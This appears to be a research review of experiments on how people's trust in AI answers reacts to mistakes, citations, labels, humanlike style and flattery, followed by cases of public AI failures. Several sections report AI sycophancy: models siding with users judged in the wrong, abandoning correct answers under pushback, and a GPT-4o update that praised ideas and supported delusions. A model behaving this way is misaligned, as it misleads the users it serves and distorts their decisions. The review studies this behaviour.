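Projection does no harm if the questions that are hard for people are also hard for AI. In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 school maths questions. It got 82% right, and it did about as well on questions that most people fail as on those that nearly everyone gets right. A mistake on an easy question was therefore no better a guide to its ability than a mistake on a hard one. That model is long out of date, so the experiment is better evidence of how people reason about AI than of which questions AI now gets wrong.

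The researchers then paid 911 people for accurately predicting how often ChatGPT would answer questions correctly. The average prediction was 80%, almost the same as ChatGPT's actual accuracy. But people predicted about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, when the true figure was roughly 80% on both. Another 222 people predicted human performance, and their predictions fell about twice as steeply with difficulty as the predictions for ChatGPT.

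People also saw whether ChatGPT had solved one question and then revised their prediction of whether it would solve another. As the model implies, a mistake on an easy question lowered their predictions more than a mistake on a hard one, by an estimated 5 percentage points or so, and a success on a hard question raised them about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. Successes on hard questions may therefore distort trust more than mistakes on easy ones.

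### Using AI for everything

Judging AI by a single level of ability can also lead people to use it for the wrong tasks. Suppose a manager sees an AI beat her staff at a hard task. If she concludes that it is more able overall, she will give it an easy task too, even if her staff do that one better. If the AI does worse than her staff at the hard task, she will stop using it for both. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, someone who projects fully never settles on using AI for only one of two tasks, even when that is the best choice.

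They tested this with maths problems that either a human or an AI could solve. Participants made 60 practice choices and learned after each one whether their pick had solved the problem. They then chose who would solve ten more problems of each type. The last column below shows the average number of those 20 problems that each choice would get right.

| Final choice | Grade-school problems solved | High-school problems solved | Right out of 20 |
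|---|---|---|---|
| Humans for both | 78% | 23% | 10.1 |
| AI for both | 66% | 66% | 13.2 |
| Humans for grade-school, AI for high-school | 78% | 66% | 14.4 |

In one experiment, 59 people were presented with an AI called Morgan, which had a humanlike logo and seemed to type its answers, while another 58 were presented with the AI as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% used the AI for everything and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group.

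More than half of the Morgan group found the best split, so most people either did not project fully or learned not to during the practice. Using the AI for everything also gave only about one fewer right answer in 20 than the best split, while using only humans would have given about four fewer. The black-box description lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, which could have reduced overuse without changing how they reasoned, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for those expectations.

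In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box description also reduced overuse, but it did not increase the share who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think these participants misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they told the second sample which problems were at grade-school level and which were at high-school level. Their explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the first results.

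### Equally useless answers to parents

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested reactions to a real chatbot, Dewey, which responds to parents' questions on ParentData.org by picking from ready-made answers that people have checked. It sometimes picks a good answer to a different question.

In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents each read three useful answers and then two useless ones, which were either reasonable or strange. To find the useless answers, the researchers looked for pairs of real conversations in which other parents had rated both answers equally useless but one much stranger. In one pair, the user wanted to know which brand of car seat to buy. One answer explained where in the car to install a seat, and the other discussed brands of baby food.

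People's estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the strange answers than after the reasonable ones. At the end, people could choose a link to either Dewey or a list of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the reasonable mistakes, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen the strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) asked Dewey a question. The difference in use is much less certain because so few people asked anything.

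Most of Dewey's answers are useful, so people put off by its strange mistakes were probably giving up a good source. But Dreyfuss and Raux did not test whether chatbots that make stranger mistakes are also wrong more often. If they are, a parent who has seen only five answers could reasonably worry more about the one on baby food.

### When easy mistakes made little difference

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected the same reaction to easy mistakes but mostly didn't find it. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

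Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The computer set a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. People do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth, so someone who expects the tool to succeed 60% of the time should bid $0.30.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Success rate seen | Average bid | Chance of success implied by the bid |
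|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

The chances of success implied by the bids are probably too low, because some people will have bid less to avoid risk or the effort of writing instructions for the tool. The success rate people saw fell by 40 points from the first row to the last, but the chance implied by their bids fell by only 12 points. Ten attempts are limited evidence, so some caution in adjusting bids was reasonable, but people reacted weakly to a large difference in reliability.

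The average bid was $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dreyfuss and Raux's results. If an easy mistake lowers the expected chance of success by 5 points more than a hard one, it should lower a bid for a $0.50 reward by only about 2.5 cents more. Anthis and colleagues' estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of that size.

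The design may also have weakened the effect. The diagrams had three to seven boxes, and they probably differed less in difficulty than grade-school and high-school maths do. Participants saw a summary of the tool's error rate before they bid, which would have drawn their attention to the number of failures and away from the kind. They also saw the diagrams in order of complexity, so the pattern was easy to spot. Someone who realised that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving their average bid unchanged. Anthis and colleagues similarly suggest that people may accept an AI with unusual weaknesses if they can see clearly what those weaknesses are.

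People's general expectations of how useful AI would be to them fell slightly more after easy failures than after hard ones. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures also bid less than those who saw five hard ones, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Together, the two papers suggest that easy mistakes lower expectations a little more than hard ones, and that the effect on use is small unless the mistake is as strange as Dewey's.

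### Recovery after confident errors

An AI that states how sure it is can mislead people both by giving a wrong answer and by expressing high confidence in it. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. The questions had fictional premises, so people could rely only on the confidence scores. They decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision and then learned whether the answer was correct.

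The AI was normally right about 70% of the time, and its confidence scores were a good guide to when it was right. After the first ten answers, some groups saw a run of wrong answers with scores of at least 70%. The scores then went back to normal.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to answer 40 | Average bet after answer 40 | Correct decisions after answer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
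| 1 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 84% |

A single confident error made no clear difference. Five confident errors lowered the average bet by more than a cent, and it had not recovered by the end. By then, people who had seen five had learned to use the scores again and were nearly as good at deciding when the AI was right as people who had seen none, but they still bet less. When the AI is right 90% of the time, each extra cent bet earns 0.8 cents on average, so betting less cost them over a cent per answer.

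These bets measure people's trust in the AI's confidence scores more than in its answers, since someone who was sure an answer was wrong could bet 10 cents that it was. Right answers with low scores reduced bets much less than confident errors did, but they cut later earnings almost as much. People gained 5.2 cents per answer if they had seen no misleading scores, 4.2 cents after five underconfident right answers and 4.0 cents after five confident errors.

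Distrust also spread from one subject to the other. When the confident errors were all about maths or all about trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. Some spread makes sense if one system answers both kinds of question, because a fault in its scores may affect both.

Sessions averaged less than seven minutes, so they can't show whether distrust lasts for days. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken distrust. But participants learned whether each answer was right and had to keep using the AI, whereas real users can give up on a chatbot. Both conditions should have helped trust recover.

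### Missing steps

In all these experiments, the researchers revealed the errors to people. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, instead asked 800 people to find errors themselves. Each person saw a picture of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its verdict. The researchers left the reasoning intact in some cases, and in the others they removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

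| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Average trust, out of 7 | Missed the error and still relied on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 16% | 3.23 | – |
| Missing step | 39% | 2.86 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 2.33 | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 2.22 | 13.0% |

When the reasoning was sound, 16% of people still reported an error. Removing a step raised that share by 24 points, while the other two changes each raised it by more than 50. Missing steps also reduced trust in the AI by less than half as much as the other changes did.

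The last column gives the percentage of people who missed the error and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more out of 7, as reported in the paper's main text. The appendix splits the same measure by whether the AI's verdict was right, and gives 35% to 42% for missing steps and 9% to 14% for the other errors. The two sets of figures can't both be correct, because the main text's 27.5% for missing steps can't be the average of groups at 35% and 42%. In both sets, though, far more people relied on flawed reasoning when the error was a missing step than when it was another kind.

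If the main-text figures are right, people noticed missing steps less often than the other errors but were not much more forgiving of them. Among those who did not notice the error, about 45% still relied on the AI after a missing step, 47% after a contradiction and 39% after an invented detail.

Some people may have noticed a missing step but not reported it. The question was whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", and a reader could reasonably say no if the step seemed too obvious to spell out. Others reported errors because they disliked the conclusion. When the reasoning was intact, 4% reported an error if the verdict matched the accepted answer and 27% if it didn't. People probably report errors for this reason more often on moral questions than on factual ones.

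AI systems have similar trouble with missing steps. Park and colleagues gave six AI models the same task, and the models found 30% to 68% of the missing steps but 70% to 94% of the contradictions. In a separate test, telling a model to look for missing steps raised its detection rate from 31% to 90%, but the model also reported errors in half of the sound reasoning.

### Which errors cost too much trust and which too little

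An error should lower trust to the extent that it shows the source is likely to be wrong again when it matters. By that standard, people probably overreact to strange mistakes, like Dewey's answer about baby food, from a source that is usually right. They also stay wary for too long after a run of confident errors if the cause has gone away. When the tasks people find hard are a poor guide to the ones AI finds hard, they make too much of mistakes on easy tasks and excuse mistakes on hard ones too readily.

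Omissions reduce trust less than they should because people often miss them, and they can do more harm than strange mistakes. A parent who asks about car seats will ignore an answer about baby food, but may buy the wrong seat after reading a sensible comparison that leaves out a safety recall. Such answers are not rare. When de la Fuente and colleagues tested chatbots on voting, incomplete or unclear answers were the most common failure.

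Park and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much this could distort a source's reputation. Suppose one chatbot's only errors are contradictions, which appear in 10% of its answers, and another's only errors are omissions. If people report errors at the rates in the experiment, including false alarms, the second chatbot could leave out something important in about 22% of its answers before people found fault with it as often as with the first. A company that relied on complaints to find its chatbot's faults would hear about many of the contradictions but very few of the omissions.

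## Experiments on references, confidence, style and agreement

People see an answer's links, layout and tone every time they use an AI system, but only sometimes find out whether the answer was right. A company can change most of these features without making its answers more accurate. Several experiments have measured how much such changes affect trust, and some also tested whether they affect people's judgement.

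### The same text with different labels and marks

In a preregistered 2024 experiment, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed 4,927 American adults nine search questions, such as whether more gun control reduces crime, with answers written by Google's AI. They randomly assigned people to six groups. One group saw only the text and was told that AI had written it. Another saw the same text formatted as an ordinary Google result and was told that AI had not written it. The other four groups saw the AI-labelled text with references, coloured highlighting, ratings from other users or an explanation of how AI search works.

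People then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and biased. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five ratings to measure trust. They also asked whether people would share the answer with an interested friend.

| Change | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to share | How often chance gave a trust effect this large |
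|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search instead of AI | +0.04 | +0.14 | 27% |
| References added | +0.09 | +0.12 | 3% |
| Highlighting added | −0.16 | −0.18 | Under 1% |
| Explanation added | −0.01 | +0.01 | 77% |
| Bad user ratings instead of good ones | −0.21 | −0.29 | Under 1% |
| One bad link instead of none | −0.02 | −0.01 | 41% |

For the last column, Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the assignments 500 times and counted how often an effect at least as large as the observed one appeared. All the effects are small. Average trust would rise by 0.1 if one person in ten gave a rating one point higher and the other ratings stayed the same.

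The evidence that the AI label lowered trust is weak. The effect is statistically significant in Li and Aral's main analysis, but that analysis treats nine ratings from one person as if they came from nine people, which overstates its certainty. The reshuffling test avoids this problem, and chance alone produced a difference this large 27% of the time. There is better evidence that the label made people less willing to share the answers. However, the layout changed along with the label, so it may explain part of either difference.

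An AI label is useful information if AI summaries are wrong more often than ordinary results, because people who know this should trust them less. But when users trust labeled summaries less, a company can gain their trust by making the label harder to notice, without changing its answers.

Li and Aral highlighted a statement in green if it had valid references and in orange if they had found conflicting evidence online. They told participants that green meant Google had found similar content, and that orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange.

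Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but no group saw green marks alone. Answers with only orange marks scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. If between a third and a half of each person's answers had only orange marks, the overall fall of 0.16 implies that answers with both colours scored between 0.04 points lower and 0.01 higher than unmarked ones, so the orange marks probably caused nearly all of the fall. Those marks pointed to disputed claims, which gave people a good reason to trust the answers less. A company that wanted to maximise trust would still do better to leave the marks out.

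The user ratings, by contrast, were random numbers. Participants read that 65% to 95% of users had found the AI's information on the topic helpful, or that only 5% to 35% had. Assuming the same split of answers between versions, good ratings raised trust and bad ones lowered it, each by about 0.1 points. Real ratings would be informative only if the raters noticed errors. A company can also improve its ratings by making answers more pleasing instead of more accurate.

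### What references add to trust

In Li and Aral's experiment, references raised trust by about the same amount even when one of the links was bad. A bad link lowered trust by an estimated 0.02 points, though the true figure could plausibly be as high as 0.05, about half of what references added. In five of the seven answers used for this comparison, the bad link was broken, and in the other two it led to an irrelevant page. Because the researchers replaced only one link per answer, the experiment can't show how people would react if every reference were invented.

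Many people probably never opened the bad links. Those who saw references clicked only about once more for every three answers than those who didn't, and some of those extra clicks may not have opened a reference. Those with references also spent six seconds longer on each page, but Li and Aral found no sign that they noticed the bad links.

People also seem to like references when they ask their own questions. In *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues describe a website where users put a question to two anonymous AI systems with web search and voted for the answer they preferred. The site collected about 12,000 votes in seven weeks. The researchers estimated how the number of citations affected the vote with a formula of this form:

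chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s* + *βx*))

Here *s* is the difference in general strength between the two systems, *x* is the difference in their citations on a normalised scale, and *β* is the weight users give to citations. The estimate of *β* was 0.209. If two systems are equally strong, a one-unit advantage in citations raises a system's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues used an LLM to check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Users rewarded supporting citations (weight 0.29) and irrelevant ones (0.27) almost equally, while citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. We can't tell from the votes whether the citations themselves influenced users, because systems that search more widely cite more pages and may also write better answers. Some users may just have liked having more to read.

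Users were also slightly less likely to prefer answers that cited Wikipedia, and slightly more likely to prefer those that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media. Miroyan and colleagues looked at some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or not current enough.

People don't always reward irrelevant citations. In a similar comparison for questions about scientific literature, *SciArena* (2025) found that supporting citations made an answer more popular and irrelevant ones made it less popular. Using the same data, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred fewer but more diverse citations. People who ask about research papers probably have more reason to look at the references, and may recognise some of them.

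Training an AI on votes like those in Search Arena would reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Supporting pages take more work to find, so the number of citations would become a poorer guide to how well supported an answer is. But votes also reward other qualities. The systems that did best in Search Arena were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They cited fewer sources than similar models because they left out irrelevant pages.

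References still help people who open them, because a reader who doubts a claim would otherwise have to find the evidence alone. Links also let outsiders check answers for other readers, as Xu and colleagues did with Google's summaries. Removing references would prevent a small rise in trust among people who don't check them, but it would make answers harder to verify.

### Humanlike descriptions and a humanlike manner

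Critics of the AI industry often warn that describing software as if it thinks makes people trust it too much. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested this with 954 people and eight pairs of invented products, such as two health apps or two language tutors. They described one product in each pair, chosen at random, in humanlike terms, with words such as "know" or "decide", and the other in plainer technical terms. Participants said which product they would trust more for themselves, which would give its users better results, or both.

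Overall, people were no more likely to choose the product with the humanlike description, but there were exceptions. In the first of the two studies, when people chose for themselves between two recommendation systems or two personal assistants, about 57% of their choices were for the one described with wording that suggested thought. The researchers arbitrarily matched types of wording to types of product, so this preference may have depended as much on the products as on the wording. People also had to choose one product, so the results can't show whether they trusted either very much.

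A chatbot's manner could matter more than an advertisement for it. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people use a financial adviser chatbot whose humanlike features varied. People who found it more humanlike had more confidence in its competence and felt more warmly towards it. This greater confidence was in turn linked to seeing less risk in following its advice among people who knew little about finance, but more risk among those who knew a lot. The researchers could assign the chatbot's features but not how humanlike people found it, so someone who already liked the chatbot may have rated it as both more humanlike and more trustworthy.

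A warm tone is almost no indication of accuracy, because a developer can give the same tone to right and wrong answers. The evidence that warmth raises trust is mixed, but Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with the chatbot Morgan suggests that a humanlike presentation leads people to misjudge which tasks an AI is good at.

### Approval from a chatbot

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of the posts on average.

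The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a situation from the forum and read an AI reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that likewise either approved or disapproved. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after approval than after disapproval, on scales of about seven points.

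| | Imagined situation | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Would use it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Believe they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |

Approval changed people's opinion of themselves more than their opinion of the AI. In the first experiment, a warm, humanlike reply had no clear effect on either opinion, apart from a borderline result for trust in the AI's integrity.

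In the remaining experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of labels. They told some of the 801 participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. Participants trusted the supposed human more, by 0.56 points for competence and 1.09 for integrity. But approval influenced participants' views of the conflict just as much when they thought it came from an AI. An AI label can therefore lower reported trust without making people less likely to be persuaded.

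These experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones and included no neutral reply. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from people disliking a chatbot that disapproved of their actions. Nobody established who was to blame in the real conflicts, so the disapproving chatbot may also have given some participants the worse advice.

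### A more accurate chatbot that people trusted less

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary chatbot with three altered versions of it. They told an "objective" version to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The other two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. All four knew about the same amount, but they behaved very differently when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer:

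| Version | Right on general knowledge questions | Right on other questions after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% |
| Ordinary | 54% | 60% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% |

Another 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated the objective version 3.73 out of 5 for trust on average, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary one. Trust ratings for the sycophantic versions did not clearly differ from those for the ordinary one.

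This doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no agreed right answer and participants had little chance to see that the objective version was more accurate under pressure. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that participants may also have disliked the way it disagreed with them rather than the disagreement itself. In a separate study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the final emails did not clearly differ between versions.

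Users can also lose trust in a chatbot when it correctly disagrees with them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes a participant who brought a mistaken theory about a technical problem to a less sycophantic chatbot. The chatbot named a different cause, but the participant kept the theory and rated the chatbot as unreliable.

### What agreement is worth when a chatbot echoes its users

Suppose a user is right on 70% of questions with two possible answers, and a chatbot is independently right on 80%. When they agree, the user is right about 90% of the time. The table shows what happens if the chatbot instead repeats the user's answer on some questions, whether or not that answer is right.

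| Questions on which the chatbot echoes the user | It agrees with the user | It is right | The user is right when it agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 80% | 90% |
| Half | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 70% |

Someone who judges the chatbot by how often it agrees with them will think it is improving as its accuracy falls. If they rate it higher for this, and the company trains it on those ratings, the company could unintentionally make it less accurate. Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to stop this, since users prefer the sycophantic versions. The chatbot's disagreements would stay just as informative, because it disagrees only when it isn't echoing the user. In the first two rows, it is right in 63% of disagreements.

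Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found less cause for concern. The 1,500 participants faced 30 kinds of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to one of two chatbots, an ordinary one or a more sycophantic one.

The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. It still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made them more accurate on questions with a right answer, by 0.12. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but did not push them further apart than if they had decided alone.

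Users also rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' findings, because the two teams made different comparisons. People seem to prefer an AI that approves of them to one that condemns them, but they don't necessarily want more flattery than they already get. Naveed and Fain's results also fit this pattern, since extra sycophancy did not increase trust in their chatbot.

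There is also no clear evidence that companies are making their models more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time. But they measured only the first reply, so their test would miss a model that starts out balanced and gives in when the user argues back. Naveed and Fain's versions differed most in accuracy when the user argued back.

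Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it, and so can still learn from the facts in a slanted answer. People who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did. The frequent users may have learned to discount the flattery, but they may also have differed in other ways, because the experiment didn't assign how often people used AI.

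## Public failures and what happened to trust afterwards

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, usually only one person sees it, and that person often misses the mistake. In a public scandal, millions of people can learn about the same error within days. If trust in an information intermediary can collapse, it should be most likely to do so then.

### What would count as a collapse

A reasonable standard for a trust collapse would be a fall of at least a quarter in trust or use within three months of a failure becoming known, with no recovery a year later. These numbers are arbitrary, but some threshold is needed to distinguish a collapse from a temporary decline. The fall should also be larger than any at similar services, since a decline across all of them would probably have another cause.

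A survey could easily detect a fall this large. If 50% of people trusted a chatbot before a scandal and a quarter of them stopped, trust would fall by 12.5 points, to 37.5%. With 1,000 people in each of two surveys, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4.5 points. But someone has to run the first survey before anyone knows there will be a scandal.

Companies and audience researchers routinely count users, but a change in use is hard to interpret as a sign of trust. When a company withdraws a faulty feature, use of the feature falls to zero whatever people thought of it. New users can also hide the loss of old ones.

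### The false biography on Wikipedia

On 26 May 2005, an anonymous editor created a short Wikipedia biography of John Seigenthaler, a retired American journalist. It claimed he had briefly been a suspect in the assassinations of both John and Robert Kennedy. According to *Retired journalist complains about false biography* (2005), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, The Signpost, someone corrected a spelling mistake three days later but left the rest alone. The false text stayed up until 23 September. Few other articles linked to the biography, and nobody knows how many people read it, because Wikipedia regularly deleted its logs.

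Most people heard about the hoax when Seigenthaler described it in *USA Today* on 29 November, after other websites had already copied the biography. In *A false Wikipedia 'biography'*, Seigenthaler (2005) compared Wikipedia to a torn feather pillow whose feathers nobody can put back. The hoaxer, a manager at a delivery company, later apologised. According to Page's *Author apologizes for fake Wikipedia biography*, the hoaxer had meant it as a joke on a co-worker and had thought Wikipedia was "some sort of 'gag' encyclopedia".

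Wikipedia responded by requiring people to register before they could create an article, and soon tightened its rules on biographies of living people. The registration requirement was a modest change because, as Newswatch's *It's online, but is it true?* (2005) points out, people needed only a username and password, and Wikipedia did not check their identity.

This case has good figures on use. The company Nielsen//NetRatings counted Wikipedia's monthly visitors before and after the scandal:

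| Month | Visitors |
|---|---|
| October 2005 | 16.3 million |
| November 2005 | 17.8 million |
| June 2006 | about 27 million |
| November 2006 | 37.8 million |
| May 2007 | 46.8 million |

The figures for both Novembers come from a Nielsen press release in Great Tech News' *Bloggers' Top-Cited Wikipedia 2006 Entries* (2007). The June figure follows from the 72% growth to May 2007 that the NZ Herald reported. The column appeared at the very end of November 2005, so that month's figure almost entirely predates the scandal. Over the next year, Wikipedia gained 20 million monthly visitors, more than in its whole history until then.

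Wikipedia's audience growth slowed in percentage terms. Visitor numbers rose by 289% in the year to September 2005, according to The Signpost's *Report shows Wikipedia audience growth over past year* (2005), and by 112% in the year to November 2006. The scandal may have contributed to the slowdown, but no website can keep almost quadrupling its audience every year.

Visitors might read Wikipedia without believing it, so how people cited it also matters. Nielsen found that mentions of Wikipedia in blogs rose by 54% in a year, while phrases such as "according to Wikipedia" rose by 200%. If both figures cover the same months, such phrases per mention almost doubled. Bloggers seem to have relied on Wikipedia more as a source of facts, although some may have quoted it to make fun of it.

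Others became more cautious. Larry Ingrassia, the business editor of the *New York Times*, told his staff not to use Wikipedia to check information for the newspaper. Lee Rainie of the Pew Internet & American Life Project said at the time that most internet users already knew to be wary online, and that the episode would reinforce this view. Neither the visitor counts nor these reactions show how public trust in Wikipedia changed.

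### Glue on pizza

Google introduced AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024. People soon shared screenshots of absurd answers on social media, including advice to use glue to stick cheese to pizza. Some errors were more dangerous, and some screenshots were fake, according to Value the Markets' *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral*.

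About two weeks after the launch, Google announced more than a dozen technical improvements. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, blamed some of the errors on nonsensical questions and satire. Her example was "How many rocks should I eat?", which has few serious answers online but has a satirical one, republished on a geological software company's site. Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries* quotes her as saying that "practically no one" had asked this before the screenshots spread. That excuse is weaker for the glue recommendation, since keeping cheese on a pizza is an ordinary cooking problem. The fixes seem to have been incomplete. On 12 June, Roytburg's *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (2024) still described glue as a persistent recommendation.

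Google wrote in its statement, *AI Overviews*, that the feature had made people more satisfied with their search results. But that compares searches with and without summaries, not people's opinions before and after the screenshots. Neither the statement nor these news reports include a before-and-after measure of trust or use, so they don't show whether trust fell.

### Apple's false news alerts and who gets the blame

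Apple's iPhones used AI to shorten news alerts, and the shortened alerts seemed to come from the news organisations' own apps. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) describes three false alerts that carried the BBC's logo. One said that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing a health insurance executive, had shot himself. Another said that Luke Littler had won the world darts final, which he had not yet played. The third said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

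The BBC complained, and Apple suspended its AI news summaries in January 2025. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* quotes Apple's promise to bring back an improved version. According to Silicon Republic, Apple planned to put the summaries in italics, warn people that they might contain errors and let users turn them off for individual apps. These changes would help people recognise an AI summary but wouldn't make it more accurate. These accounts give no figures on trust in Apple's summaries or in the BBC before and after the false alerts.

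Someone who doesn't realise that Apple's software wrote an alert has every reason to blame the BBC for it. Even people who know that an AI wrote a summary may hold the news organisation partly responsible. The BBC published a survey of 2,000 people in the UK on this question in October 2025, which Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, summarises:

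| Opinion | Share of UK adults |
|---|---|
| AI providers should ensure that AI answers are accurate | 36% |
| The government or regulators should set and enforce the rules | 31% |
| News providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name | 23% |
| The news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news | 35% |

The first three shares add up to 90%, so people probably had to choose one of those answers. The fourth seems to come from a separate question that named only the news source. More people therefore held the news organisation responsible when the question did not mention anyone else.

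The EBU and BBC also report that 42% of adults would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and they may forget their doubts or never notice the error. The BBC also has an interest in showing that AI companies' mistakes harm news organisations. The survey is good evidence that many people think a news source shares responsibility for an AI's errors, but weaker evidence that they would trust it less in practice.

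A small loss of trust in the news source could be reasonable. Suppose 1% of a newspaper's articles contain an error that an AI copies into its summary, and the AI adds an error to the summaries of another 10%. A reader who spots a mistake but does not open the article should think there is a 91% chance that the AI introduced it. The mistake is therefore slight evidence against the newspaper and much stronger evidence against the AI.

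Some broadcasters fear that distrust will spread further. In *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), EBU media director Jean Philip De Tender warned that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all". The study graded AI answers but did not test this prediction. In the BBC's survey, just over a third of UK adults still said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

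### An overly flattering ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, an OpenAI update made the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the model flattered users and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints from users that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

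About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company promised to change its training methods and the standing instructions it gives the model, and to add safeguards for honesty. Neither of OpenAI's statements gives figures on trust or use before and after the update.

Simon and colleagues ran the closest survey five to eleven weeks after the rollback began. There is no comparable figure from just before the update, so the survey can't show whether trust in ChatGPT fell. Even surveys before and after the update might have missed the effect, because the update could have raised trust among the people it flattered, as approval did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and lowered it among those who read about the flattery.

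### Wrong health advice in AI Overviews

In 2026, the *Guardian* reported that health experts had found misleading medical advice in Google's AI Overviews. Google disputed the findings and said that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", according to Search Engine Journal. But it removed the summaries for two searches about the normal range of liver test results, as Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reported. Other wordings of the same question may still have produced a summary.

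A later investigation looked at the health warnings on Google's AI Overviews. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that the warnings did not appear when people first saw the advice, and that Google put them below the summary in smaller, lighter type. Google did not deny this.

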